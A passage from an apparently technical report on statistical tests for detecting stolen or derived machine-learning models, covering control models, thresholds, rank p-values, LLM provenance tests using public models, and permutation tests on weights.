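The remedy looks promising, but the independent models in these main experiments were easy cases. They started from a different version of CLIP, with its own weights, and were trained on other images. An honest competitor might fine-tune the victim's own base model on the other half of the victim's collection, which is closer to the conditions that caused the false matches. The paper also reports an independent result for each of three other model families, all above 0.01. If each of the five results represents one model, the absence of false matches is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45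 per cent.

Overlap is probably a weakness here too. In this report's terms, B is an independent model with an overlap rate of 0.5, but it has trained on none of the images used in the test. A competitor who lawfully trained on the whole collection would have seen all of them, and its outputs might resemble the victim's more than B's do. In one of the paper's own experiments, B trained on the full set, and the method missed most kinds of pirated model and flagged the independent model. This suggests that the method relies on B not having seen the test images.

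### Shared teachers

A developer may lawfully train a model on the outputs of another model, its *teacher*, for example if the teacher's licence allows it. If the victim and the suspect were both trained on the same teacher's outputs, each may have inherited the teacher's mistakes even though neither was copied from the other. None of the experiments above tests two models with the same teacher, so the size of this effect is unknown.

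Arithmetic suggests it could be large. If each student matches the teacher's answer on a share a of the fingerprint inputs, the two students must agree on a share of at least 2a − 1. In the experiment by Lukas and colleagues described earlier, new extracted models matched their victim's label on an average of 85 per cent of the fingerprint images. Two students at that level would agree with each other on at least 70 per cent, whereas new independent models matched the victim on only 42 per cent.

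That fingerprint came from the teacher, which makes agreement between the students more likely. In a real dispute, the owner would build the fingerprint from the victim, which is also a student, and could choose inputs on which the victim and the teacher give different answers. A match on those inputs would be harder to explain by the shared teacher. The tester should also train the controls on the teacher's outputs, with new seeds, because controls without a teacher would make any other student of the same teacher look suspicious.

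## Setting the threshold and reading the result

After training and scoring suitable controls, the tester still has to decide how high the suspect's score must be for it to count as pirated. Published methods often leave this step vague. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) reviewed watermarking schemes for image classifiers and found that many papers gave no method for deriving a threshold.

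### Three threshold rules

Liu and colleagues describe three rules for setting the threshold. An *independent threshold* is the highest score among a set of independent models, an *extracted threshold* is the lowest score among models extracted from the victim, and a *mixed threshold* averages the two groups. The table gives the CIFAR-10 values of these thresholds for dataset inference and for the fingerprint of Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum.

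| Rule | Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum's fingerprint | Dataset inference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28.0 | 90.0 |
| Extracted | 87.0 | 72.8 |
| Mixed | 57.5 | 81.4 |

The fingerprint figures are the percentages of inputs on which a model gives the same label as the victim. The dataset-inference figures are effect sizes rescaled to percentages. Each mixed value is the midpoint between the other two.

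The independent threshold has a known error rate if an independently trained suspect would be the same kind of model as the controls. Each of the n + 1 models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so such a suspect scores higher than all n controls with probability 1/(n + 1). That is about 9 per cent with ten controls and 1 per cent with 99. Liu and colleagues warn that this rule makes false accusations easy. This is true with few controls, but the tester can reduce the risk by training more of them.

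The extracted threshold limits missed thefts instead. A new stolen model made in the same way as the m models that set the threshold falls below all of them with probability 1/(m + 1). This probability may not hold if a thief uses a different method, and the rule gives no information about false positives. Liu and colleagues made their extracted models by fine-tuning the victim on labels it had predicted, so these models started from the victim's weights and stayed very close to it. A model trained from scratch on the victim's answers could easily score below the threshold of 87.0 and go undetected. In the fingerprint's original experiments, new models of that kind averaged 85 per cent.

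Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible for realistic use, but it doesn't guarantee either error rate. With a gap as wide as 28.0 to 87.0, a mixed threshold of 57.5 leaves a margin of 29.5 points on each side. On CelebA, a collection of labelled faces, one watermarking scheme had an independent threshold of 55.0 and an extracted threshold of 56.0, so a shift of half a point in either direction from its mixed threshold of 55.5 would cause an error.

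A threshold from one experiment may not suit another. In the original experiments, new independent models matched the victim on 42 per cent of the fingerprint on average, so a tester who used the threshold of 28.0 would have flagged a typical independent model. Liu and colleagues want a single threshold for all claims, fixed before anyone makes a claim. It is safer to fix the rule for setting the threshold and the number of controls in advance, then compute the threshold for each victim. Either way, the tester has to commit to the threshold or the rule before seeing the suspect's score, because anyone who knows the score can pick a threshold that gives the verdict they want.

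### When no threshold works

For dataset inference, the independent threshold is higher than the extracted one. At least one independent model scored 90.0, while at least one extracted model scored only 72.8, so any threshold low enough to catch that extracted model also flags that independent one. The mixed threshold of 81.4 misclassifies both models, but readers can't tell this from the number alone.

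The same reversal occurred on ImageNet, where independent models scored 76.5 and extracted ones 62.6, and on CelebA, where they scored 20.0 and 8.2. Liu and colleagues attribute the independent models' high scores to the false matches that Szyller and colleagues found between models trained on separate data from the same distribution.

A tester should compare the highest independent score with the lowest pirated score before choosing a threshold. If the independent score is higher, no threshold can classify every model correctly. The tester then has to check all the scores to see whether one odd model is responsible or the two groups overlap throughout. Finding no overlap is encouraging, but a tester with only a handful of models from each group can easily miss one.

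### A threshold from the mean and standard deviation

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* sets its threshold with a formula. Its method, LLMPrint, uses about 300 prompts, each tuned so that the victim slightly prefers one of two words as the start of its answer. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the suspect has the same preference. The threshold is

τ = μ + 1.64σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of 13 unrelated models. The paper presents this as 95 per cent confidence, because 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

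That figure holds only if the tester knows μ and σ exactly. If the tester estimates them from 13 models, the expected false positive rate is about 7 per cent, even if the scores are normal. If the scores are not normal, the rate could be as high as 1/(1 + 1.64²) ≈ 27 per cent, even with μ and σ known. Thirteen models are too few to check the shape of the upper tail, which is the only part that matters here.

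### One model, many measurements

A suspect's answers to thousands of fingerprint inputs are repeated observations of one model, so it is a mistake to count each answer as an independent data point. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the same mistake in network experiments, where a million data packets from a single run amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times". This mistake, called pseudoreplication, can make the margin of error far too small.

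In a similarity test, the tester wants to know how independent models score, so the unit is a separately trained model. Suppose that independent model i gets the score

s_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

on fingerprint j. Here μ is the average over all such models, a_i is the model's own deviation from that average, and e_ij is the variation between fingerprints. If a_i and e_ij have standard deviations σ_a and σ_e, the average of one model's scores over k fingerprints has a standard deviation of

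√(σ_a² + σ_e²/k).

With σ_a = 0.10 and σ_e = 0.15, this comes to 0.180 for one fingerprint, 0.105 for 20 and 0.100 for 1,000. Extra fingerprints measure the suspect more precisely, but they don't reduce the variation between models. The tester needs more control models to find out how large that variation is.

Extra measurements can make a test worse. Sending each LLMPrint prompt to the suspect model more than about 100 times slightly raised the false positive rate. Yang, Geng and colleagues found that MetaV, an earlier method that trains all its fingerprints together with one verifier, became less accurate beyond a certain number of fingerprints. They suggest it overfitted to the few models used to train it.

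A large set of control models can also consist mostly of repeated measurements of a few base models. LLMPrint's false positive rate was zero in 16 of 20 comparisons and never above 1.5 per cent, over hundreds of suspects. But the unrelated suspects for each victim were all fine-tuned or compressed versions of the study's four other base models. The results show that fine-tuning and compression rarely create a false match. As evidence about independently trained base models, however, the suspects count as much closer to four observations than to several hundred, and zero false positives among four models is compatible with a true rate of up to 53 per cent.

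### A t-test on 20 fingerprints

Peng and colleagues compare the averages, as described earlier, with a two-sample t-test at the 0.05 level, using 20 fingerprint scores from the suspect model. Those 20 scores are repeated measurements of one model, so the test can flag an ordinary difference between independently trained models as theft.

Their own CIFAR-10 results show how badly this could go. Independent GoogLeNets averaged 0.298, with a standard deviation of 0.168, and independent ResNets averaged 0.048, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Suppose the suspect is an innocent GoogLeNet, the controls are ResNets, and each side has 20 scores with these averages and standard deviations. Then

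t = (0.298 − 0.048) / √(0.168²/20 + 0.016²/20) ≈ 6.6,

which gives a p-value of about one in a million. The test would call the GoogLeNet pirated, although pirated GoogLeNets score about 0.99. With 100 fingerprints on each side, t would rise to about 15 and the wrong verdict would look even more certain.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Peng and colleagues didn't report this comparison and their standard deviations may combine variation between models with variation between fingerprints. They report an average p-value of 0.69 for independent GoogLeNets, so their reference scores must have been higher than those of the ResNets. But using controls with a mix of architectures would not necessarily prevent the error. If the 20 control scores came equally from all four architectures in the experiment, t would still be about 2.8 and the p-value about 0.004.

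The published p-values are averages over 30 repetitions of the test, and averaging can hide false positives. For independent VGG networks on TinyImageNet, the average was 0.16. Twenty-five p-values of 0.01 and five of 0.89 would give the same average, but the test would have flagged an independent model in 25 of the 30 repetitions.

The remedy is to average each model's scores into one number and compare the suspect's number with the controls' numbers. If the controls' numbers are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, the appropriate statistic is

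t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n)),

where x is the suspect's number and n is the number of controls. Suppose there are ten GoogLeNet controls, and the published figures describe variation between models. A suspect at 0.298 then gets t = 0, and a suspect at 0.99 gets t ≈ 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.002. However, similarity scores often pile up near 0 or 1, so a method that doesn't assume a normal distribution is safer.

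### Ranking the suspect among the controls

The simplest such method uses only the order of the scores. With n controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1).

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the suspect is independent, every ordering of the n + 1 models is equally likely. Under this assumption, an independent suspect has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

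The same formula appears in permutation tests, which compare a result with those from random reshufflings of the data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. The added 1 counts the suspect itself. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that software often leaves it out, which understates the p-value by about 1/m for m permutations. In a theft test, leaving it out would give a suspect that scored higher than all 19 controls a p-value of zero instead of 0.05.

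The number of controls sets the smallest p-value a tester can reach. A p-value of 0.05 requires 19 controls, all scoring below the suspect, and 0.01 requires 99. Peng and colleagues trained ten independent models for each architecture, so a comparison within one architecture can't give a p-value below 1/11 ≈ 0.09, however close the suspect is to the victim.

In the invented case at the beginning, the suspect scored 0.80 and the first ten controls scored at most 0.35. That comparison also gives a p-value of 1/11 ≈ 0.09, because the p-value depends on the suspect's rank and ignores the size of the gap. The ten controls with matching data and architecture scored between 0.70 and 0.85. If three of them scored 0.80 or more, the p-value would be 4/11 ≈ 0.36.

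Exchangeability fails whenever the controls differ systematically from an honest suspect, as the first ten did in the invented case. A low p-value then means only that the suspect is unlike those controls. Controls used to select the fingerprint inputs aren't exchangeable with a new suspect either.

If the tester doesn't know the suspect's architecture or overlap rate, the safe approach is to compute a p-value for each lawful combination and report the largest. In the costed plan for a small classifier, each of the four cells has 20 controls for setting the threshold. A threshold at the highest of all 80 scores flags independently trained models like those in any one cell at most 1/21 of the time, or about 4.8 per cent.

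It also helps to rank the suspect among known pirated models by counting how many score no higher than it does. A suspect that scores above all the independent models and below all the pirated ones, as the GoogLeNet would among ResNets, fits neither group. The tester should then look for better controls instead of making an accusation.

An owner who tests many suspects needs smaller p-values. Among 50 honest suspects, a test at the 0.05 level will flag 2.5 on average. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 50, so each accusation requires a p-value of 0.001 and at least 999 controls. Training that many large models is infeasible. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes the same obstacle for people who claim that a developer trained on their data. They must show a low false positive rate, but measuring it directly would require training new large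 models without the disputed data.

### What zero errors can rule out

A perfect result on a few held-out models is weak evidence of a low error rate. Sun and colleagues reported no false positives for DeepCore on 21 independent models, but by the bound given earlier, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A single error raises the upper bound on the false positive rate considerably. One false positive in 21 is a rate of about 5 per cent, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to 21 per cent. Papers should therefore give the counts as well as the rate.

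The bound is consistent with the rank calculation, in which 19 controls are enough for a false positive rate of 5 per cent. That 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 controls the tester might have trained. A particular set may happen to contain only low scorers, and its threshold could have a true false positive rate of up to 15 per cent, again at 95 per cent confidence.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no owner could defend in court. Suppose 90 of 100 independent models score below every pirated model and the other ten score above every pirated model. The AUC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches even one pirated model also flags at least 10 per cent of the independent ones.

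Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard. *Reading Between the Lines* goes partway towards this for language models by reporting, alongside the full AUC, a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 5 per cent. Measuring performance at 0.1 per cent would take far more controls than most studies have, since even 1,000 controls would produce only one false positive on average.

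### From error rates to accusations

A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate can be wrong in most of its accusations. Suppose that one suspect in 50 is stolen, and that the test detects 99 per cent of stolen models and flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Among 1,000 suspects, 20 are stolen and the test flags 19.8 of them on average. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. The share of its accusations that are right is

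19.8 / (19.8 + 49) ≈ 0.29.

The table gives this share for other false positive rates and other proportions of stolen models, with detection fixed at 99 per cent.

| False positive rate | 1 suspect in 50 stolen | 1 in 10 stolen | 1 in 2 stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 46% | 88% |
| 5% | 29% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The top row uses the upper bound on the false positive rate of a method that made no errors on 21 controls. If the owner used such a method to screen the market, 87 per cent of its accusations could be wrong, even though its published false positive rate is zero.

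The right-hand column is closer to a case in which the owner already has other evidence, such as query logs that show somebody collecting answers on a large scale. The same test result is much stronger there, but the other evidence has to be separate from the similarity score. An owner who tests a competitor because its model behaves like the victim model has already used part of the evidence that the test measures. Independently trained models chosen this way will also score higher than randomly chosen controls, so the true false positive rate is higher than the measured one.

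A negative result is weak evidence against theft if the test often misses the kind of theft in dispute. Yang, Geng and colleagues found that their method, *LiteGuard*, had an AUC of 0.996 on fine-tuned copies of an image classifier, but only 0.786 on distilled ones. For models that predict properties of proteins, its AUC on distilled copies was 0.534, barely better than guessing. Suppose the owner thinks theft is as likely as not, and the test detects half of all distilled models while flagging 1 per cent of independently trained models. After a negative result, the probability of theft is still 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.495) ≈ 34 per cent.

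### What a report must state

A reader can check an accusation only if the tester's report includes the following:

- the definition of an independent model, and the kinds of theft that the test is meant to detect
- the number of separately trained controls for each combination of architecture and overlap, with models that share a base grouped together
- which controls helped to build the fingerprint, which set the threshold and which measured the errors
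- the threshold, the rule behind it, and proof that the tester fixed both before scoring the suspect
- the suspect's score as a single number, next to the score of every control and every known pirated model
- the rank p-value for each lawful combination that might describe the suspect
- false positives as a count out of the number of held-out models, with the upper bound
- the detection rate at the chosen threshold, separately for each kind of theft
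- how the owner came to suspect this model, and how many others the owner tested
- the assumed share of stolen models behind any statement about the probability of theft, and the evidence for it

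## Using public models as controls when retraining is too costly

Training 30 control models costs about 150 dollars at the prices assumed for the small image classifier. Training 30 language models like GPT-3 would cost 360 million dollars, based on Sun and colleagues' estimate of 12 million each. Newer models need even more hardware. Meta used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each to train Llama 3, according to *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025). Even a tester who could afford this would lack the training data and methods, which developers of large models rarely publish in full.

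When retraining is too costly, testers use public models as controls. They don't have to train these models, but they can't choose the architecture, data or random seed, and often can't check the training history.

### A test based on next words

Nikolić and colleagues consider a start-up that downloads a company's language model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch. Their test is designed to detect this and other modifications that take little compute, and it needs only query access. It isn't designed to detect models trained from scratch on the answers of the company's model.

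1. The tester collects T unfinished sentences that have no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. The tester sends them to the suspect g, the victim f and the controls c₁ to cₘ, and records the first word or word fragment that each model adds.
3. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the victim agree, μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)], where 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The tester computes the same share μᵢ for the suspect and each control.
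4. For each control, a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) checks whether μ is significantly higher than μᵢ. The tester calls the suspect a derivative of the victim only if μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

The controls should match the victim's domain and abilities. If the victim writes Python code for French speakers, for example, good controls would be other French models, other Python models or, ideally, models that do both.

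Because the tester runs m tests, Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with α/(m − k + 1). This is stricter than necessary, because the correction guards against an error in any one of the tests, while an accusation requires all of them to succeed. If one control really is as close to the suspect as the victim is, a false accusation requires an error in that control's test, which has a chance of at most 5 per cent even without the correction.

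In this test, each control is a model that the suspect might have been derived from instead of the victim. The tester measures how closely each control resembles the suspect and checks whether the victim resembles the suspect more. In the image-classifier tests, the controls stand in for the suspect instead, so the tester compares them with the victim and checks whether the suspect is more similar to the victim than they are.

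An independently trained suspect can fail the second kind of comparison just because some model has to be the most similar to it, and that model may be the victim. If the victim and ten controls are all equally likely to be the closest, the victim will be closest in 1/11 ≈ 9 per cent of cases. With enough prompts, the test will flag nearly all of those cases, even though each z-test uses a 5 per cent level.

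The tester can also make the original comparison without more queries, because the recorded answers show how often the victim agrees with each control. If the controls are comparable to the suspect, ranking the suspect among them gives the p-value described in the previous section.

### A worked example

Suppose the suspect agrees with the victim on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55 per cent. The average of the two rates is 0.585, so

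z = (0.62 − 0.55) / √(0.585 × 0.415 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.2.

The one-sided p-value is about 0.0007. The p-values for the other controls are smaller, so the test flags the suspect even with 50 controls and the correction.

This is strong evidence that the suspect would also agree more with the victim than with that control on other prompts of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that the suspect derives from the victim. Nikolić and colleagues compared pairs of small pre-trained models, which are trained on general text and not yet adapted to a task. The average pair agreed on 33 per cent of prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-2 Large agreed on 64 per cent with Megatron-GPT2-345M, a separately trained model of similar design from Nvidia. Using 4,000 prompts at the same rates would double z to 6.4, but the tester would learn nothing more about how independently trained models score.

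The formula for z treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but the tester used the same prompts and the same suspect answers for both. A paired test accounts for this by using only the prompts on which the suspect agrees with one of the two models and not the other. If b is the share on which it agrees only with the victim and c the share on which it agrees only with the control, then

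z = (b − c)√T / √(b + c).

| Share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with both | b | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (the minimum possible) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| 0.34 (if the two kinds of agreement are unrelated) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 5.4 |

The same prompts tend to be easy for different language models, so the last row is more realistic than the first. Reusing the prompts therefore probably makes the published test more conservative, and it doesn't change the conclusion in this example.

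A tester can also save the victim's and controls' answers and reuse the same prompts for later suspects. When Nikolić and colleagues repeated their experiments with five different sets of 1,000 prompts, precision and recall varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The prompts have to stay secret, though, because a thief who knew them could train the copy to answer them differently.

### How accurate the test was

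Nikolić and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Their BENCH-A collection has 10 pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and 100 models fine-tuned from them. BENCH-B has 57 smaller pre-trained models, 383 derived models and 148 with no known relative. BENCH-B's labels are less reliable because the researchers inferred some from names, descriptions or similar weights. In both collections, the researchers used all the pre-trained models as controls, without matching them to a particular victim.

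Precision is the share of accusations that are right, and recall is the share of derived models that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, BENCH-A | Recall, BENCH-A | Precision, BENCH-B | Recall, BENCH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent. Precision fell as the number of prompts rose because a larger sample also picks up weaker similarities unrelated to ancestry.

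High precision doesn't establish a low false positive rate. Every suspect in BENCH-A was a derived model, so a wrong answer meant naming the wrong parent, and the results don't measure how often models trained from scratch are wrongly accused. For BENCH-B at 2,000 prompts, the figures imply about 295 correct accusations and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 were against the 148 models with no known relative, the false positive rate would be about 17 per cent. It would be lower if some of the 26 matched a derived model with the wrong parent.

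Precision rose to almost 100 per cent when the test considered only one suspected parent, named in advance. But the researchers picked the false parents in those trials at random, whereas a real owner accuses a model because it already looks similar to their own. In BENCH-A, the controls also included the suspect's true parent, which protects a wrongly accused model. A model trained from scratch has no parent to include, so it would lack this protection.

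Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, it fell to 55 per cent on BENCH-A and to below 10 per cent on BENCH-B. BENCH-B includes specialised models, and a coding model, for instance, will look suspiciously close to another coding model if none of the controls is a coding model.

To use fewer queries, Nikolić and colleagues also tried choosing each prompt from 64 candidates, favouring those on which the victim and the controls disagreed. This cut agreement between the closest pair from 64 to 16 per cent, and 500 chosen prompts did about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, this method uses the same controls to choose the prompts and to judge the suspect, so the z-tests' stated error rate no longer holds.

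### How alike separately developed models are

A model can easily be another's nearest neighbour without having been copied from it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, while Gemini's correlated at about 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed the average correlation.

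If OpenAI had suspected Claude of deriving from GPT-4o and used Gemini as the only control, a rival-parent test would have flagged Claude, although nothing in the study suggests that it derives from GPT-4o. With 568 questions, the gap between the two correlations, 0.82 and 0.74, is about 3.5 standard errors if we treat them as independent.

A long list of controls may also provide fewer independent comparisons than its length suggests, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often shared the same mistake and outvoted it.

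### Later designs

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* replaces the separate z-tests with one test on a pool of possible parents. It measures each candidate's distance from the suspect, then repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates, prompt by prompt, to estimate how large the closest candidate's lead would be by chance. If the actual lead is significantly larger, the method moves that candidate into a "provenance set" and tests the rest again, stopping when the lead is no longer significant. The set can be empty or contain several generations of ancestors.

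On a benchmark of 455 models, where two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. On pairs from BENCH-A, its precision was 0.99 and its recall was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on the distance measure. The z-tests had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.89. Another trial used 200 suspects, half of which had a parent in the pool. Precision stayed above 0.97, so the method wrongly flagged at most about three of the 100 suspects without a parent there.

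Its mathematical guarantee is less useful to an accused developer because it limits missed ancestors rather than false accusations. With enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − α. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. When an honest model happens to be closest to the victim, this definition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether it descends from the victim.

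The method of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, uses three public models as fixed reference points. At a false positive rate of 3 per cent, it detected 54 to 100 per cent of derived models, depending on the victim. For the victim Qwen3-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with one reference, 0.939 with two and 0.961 with three. Adding references didn't steadily improve the test, and even three give little idea of how much independently trained models vary. The method did badly when a thief merged the stolen model with another. For one victim, the AUC on merged models was 0.11, which means they usually scored lower than unrelated models.

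Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses public diffusion models to represent the null hypothesis, a model with no special knowledge of the owner's data. The owner keeps some training images secret. To prove ownership, the owner must show that the suspect model reconstructs an improbably large share of these images well, and that the victim model reconstructs them much better than the public models do. Both results need a p-value below 10⁻⁶, and the gap between the victim model and each public model must exceed two standard deviations.

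The gap was 16 to 87 standard deviations for victims trained from scratch, but 2.4 to 2.7 when the victim and the reference shared the base model Stable Diffusion v1.4. The method also missed a model trained from scratch on 50,000 images generated by the victim.

These references give an honest suspect little protection, because the test compares them with the victim but not with the suspect. The suspect's p-value depends on an assumed rate of false hits. With 5,000 secret images and an assumed rate of one in 1,000, chance produces about five hits, and 20 are enough for a p-value below 10⁻⁶. If an honest model were good at this kind of image and its real rate were five in 1,000, it would average 25 hits and the test would usually flag it.

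Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that a tester can still build a reference model. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, fine-tune the victim model on 100 secret text records before its release, and fine-tune a reference model on 1,000 other records from the same collection. They count a record as memorised if the suspect model gives it a higher probability than slightly reworded versions, by a clearly wider margin than the reference model does. In one experiment, they took copies of LLaMA-2 already fine-tuned on the secret records and fine-tuned them further on three other datasets, as a thief might. The test then recognised 12 to 16 per cent of the secret records without the reference model and 76 to 79 per cent with it.

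The test allows 5 per cent of unseen records to count as memorised, so its false positive rate applies to text records rather than to independent models. Picking the secret records at random is a good safeguard, because an independent model should then treat them like the rest of the collection, even if it trained on all of it. The drawbacks are that the owner must mark the victim in advance and that the suspect's interface must return probabilities.

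*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds its fingerprint using only the victim model. The method adds text to multiple-choice questions to push the victim towards an answer it would otherwise almost never give, then counts how often the suspect gives the same answer. The AUC was perfect for three of the four model families and averaged 0.986 across all four, which implies about 0.944 for the fourth. Very strong alterations also pushed independent models towards the chosen answer, so the method limits their strength. A tester still needs independent models to choose a threshold and measure the errors.

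| Method | Role of the other models | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Rival parents, tested one by one | Precision 0.90–0.95, recall 0.80–0.90 |
| *Provable Model Provenance Set* | A pool of possible parents, tested together | Precision 0.99, recall 0.92–0.96 on BENCH-A pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Three fixed reference points | 54–100% of derived models detected at a 3% false positive rate |
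| Jiang and colleagues | Comparison with the victim only | 73–99% of secret images recognised at a nominal 0.1% false positive rate per image |
| Xu and colleagues | One reference fine-tuned on matched text | 76–79% of secret records recognised at a 5% false positive rate per record, after further fine-tuning of LLaMA-2 |
| Wu and colleagues | None in building the fingerprint | Average AUC 0.986 |

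### What goes wrong with borrowed controls

A control that shares an undisclosed ancestor with the suspect will agree with it unusually often, which can hide a theft. Such relatives are easy to overlook. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama-3.2-3B as a control for Llama-3.2-1B, but Meta derived both from larger Llama models. They also list Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B as separate pre-trained models, but Sailor's developers built it by training Qwen1.5 further, and the two models agreed on 61 per cent of prompts.

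Not every related model should be excluded, though, because a victim built on a public base model needs controls built on the same base. One of the victims in Yang and colleagues' experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built on a Llama model, but the three reference models came from Mistral, Google and Microsoft. Without a Llama model among the references, a high score could mean either that the suspect was copied from DeepSeek's model or that it was built independently on the same base.

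Weak or old controls cause false accusations. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so two strong recent models may agree more with each other than either does with a model from 2020. Controls should therefore be close to the suspect in release date, size and measured ability. Many of BENCH-B's controls, such as GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, would be far too weak for a dispute over a leading model in 2026.

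Choosing better models can't fully solve the problem of undisclosed training data. Without the suspect's and the controls' training records, the tester can't tell whether the controls share as much training data with the victim as the suspect does. Mistakes can happen even with well-known datasets. Jiang and colleagues require that references were never trained on the secret images. For CIFAR-10, the secret images were 5,000 of the dataset's 50,000 training images, and the reference was a Google model trained on CIFAR-10, so its training included the secret images unless Google happened to leave them out.

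The tester also can't verify that a public model never learned from the victim's answers. In a dispute over a copy of Claude, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would be doubtful controls, because Anthropic accuses all three companies of distilling Claude. If the accusation is true, these models will resemble both Claude and other models distilled from it, which could hide a theft. The tester should report the result with and without these controls, and treat the test as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

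The most important control, an independently trained model with the victim's architecture and training data, is usually missing. For a large commercial model, only the victim's owner may be able to train one. Some small public models come close. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia-410M on a large text collection and a second model of the same design on the same collection with duplicates removed. Nikolić and colleagues found that the two agreed on 62 per cent of prompts, the same figure that led to an accusation in the worked example. Pairs like this show how much agreement shared data and design can produce without copying, but it isn't known whether the figure would be similar for models hundreds of times larger.

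## Replacing control models with permuted copies of the weights

A tester who has both models' weights can sometimes test for theft without an independently trained control model. Zhu and colleagues, who define independence by the models' starting weights, permute the victim's weights to make as many substitute controls as they need, without training any.

### Why the order of the units is arbitrary

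A language model such as Llama 2 is a stack of blocks, and each block contains a layer of thousands of *hidden units*. A unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result on. In its simplest form the layer computes

f(x) = D σ(Ux),

where row i of the matrix U holds unit i's incoming weights, column i of D holds its outgoing weights, and σ is the simple function. If we swap the first two rows of U and the first two columns of D, two units change places and the layer's output stays the same. Every ordering of the units gives a network that behaves identically.

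Ordinary training also treats all orderings of the units alike. The starting weights of every unit come from the same random distribution, and standard optimisers apply the same rule to every unit. If the starting weights had been drawn in a different order, training on the same data would have produced the same network with its units in that order. Training is therefore as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the victim as the victim itself, so the copies are exchangeable with the original.

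The order of a model's units can reveal copying. When a thief fine-tunes a stolen model, each unit stays in its original position. An independently trained model may contain a very similar unit, but it will be in the same position only by chance.

### The test and its guarantee

1. The tester chooses a score for how well two sets of weights match position by position, such as the distance between them with its sign reversed, and computes it for the victim and the suspect.
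2. The tester shuffles the victim's units at random and computes the score again, T times in all.
3. The p-value is the rank of the real score:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies scoring at least as high) / (T + 1).

This is the formula for ranking a suspect among controls, except that the substitutes now stand in for the victim. Zhu and colleagues break ties at random. (The pseudocode in their preprint would return 0 for a suspect that beats every copy, but their theorem and their reported values agree with the formula above.)

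The theorem has three conditions. The distribution of the victim's starting weights must be the same under every reordering. Reordering the weights before training must give the same result as reordering them afterwards, and the suspect must be independent of the victim. When all three hold, the p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1), …, 1, so with T = 99 a test at the 0.01 level flags an independent suspect exactly 1 per cent of the time.

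The first two conditions concern only the victim's training, which the owner knows about without having to trust the suspect's maker. The common optimisers SGD and Adam satisfy the second condition, but an optimiser that gave each unit a learning rate based on its position would not. Dropout breaks the symmetry once we fix which units it disables, but Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for randomised training that covers dropout.

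None of the conditions involves training data, which influence what the units learn but not which position each one occupies. The guarantee therefore holds at any overlap rate, including 1, regardless of the suspect's accuracy or optimiser. No finite set of trained controls can prove such strict independence from training data. However, the guarantee does not extend to the random seed, because a shared default seed puts the same units in the same positions.

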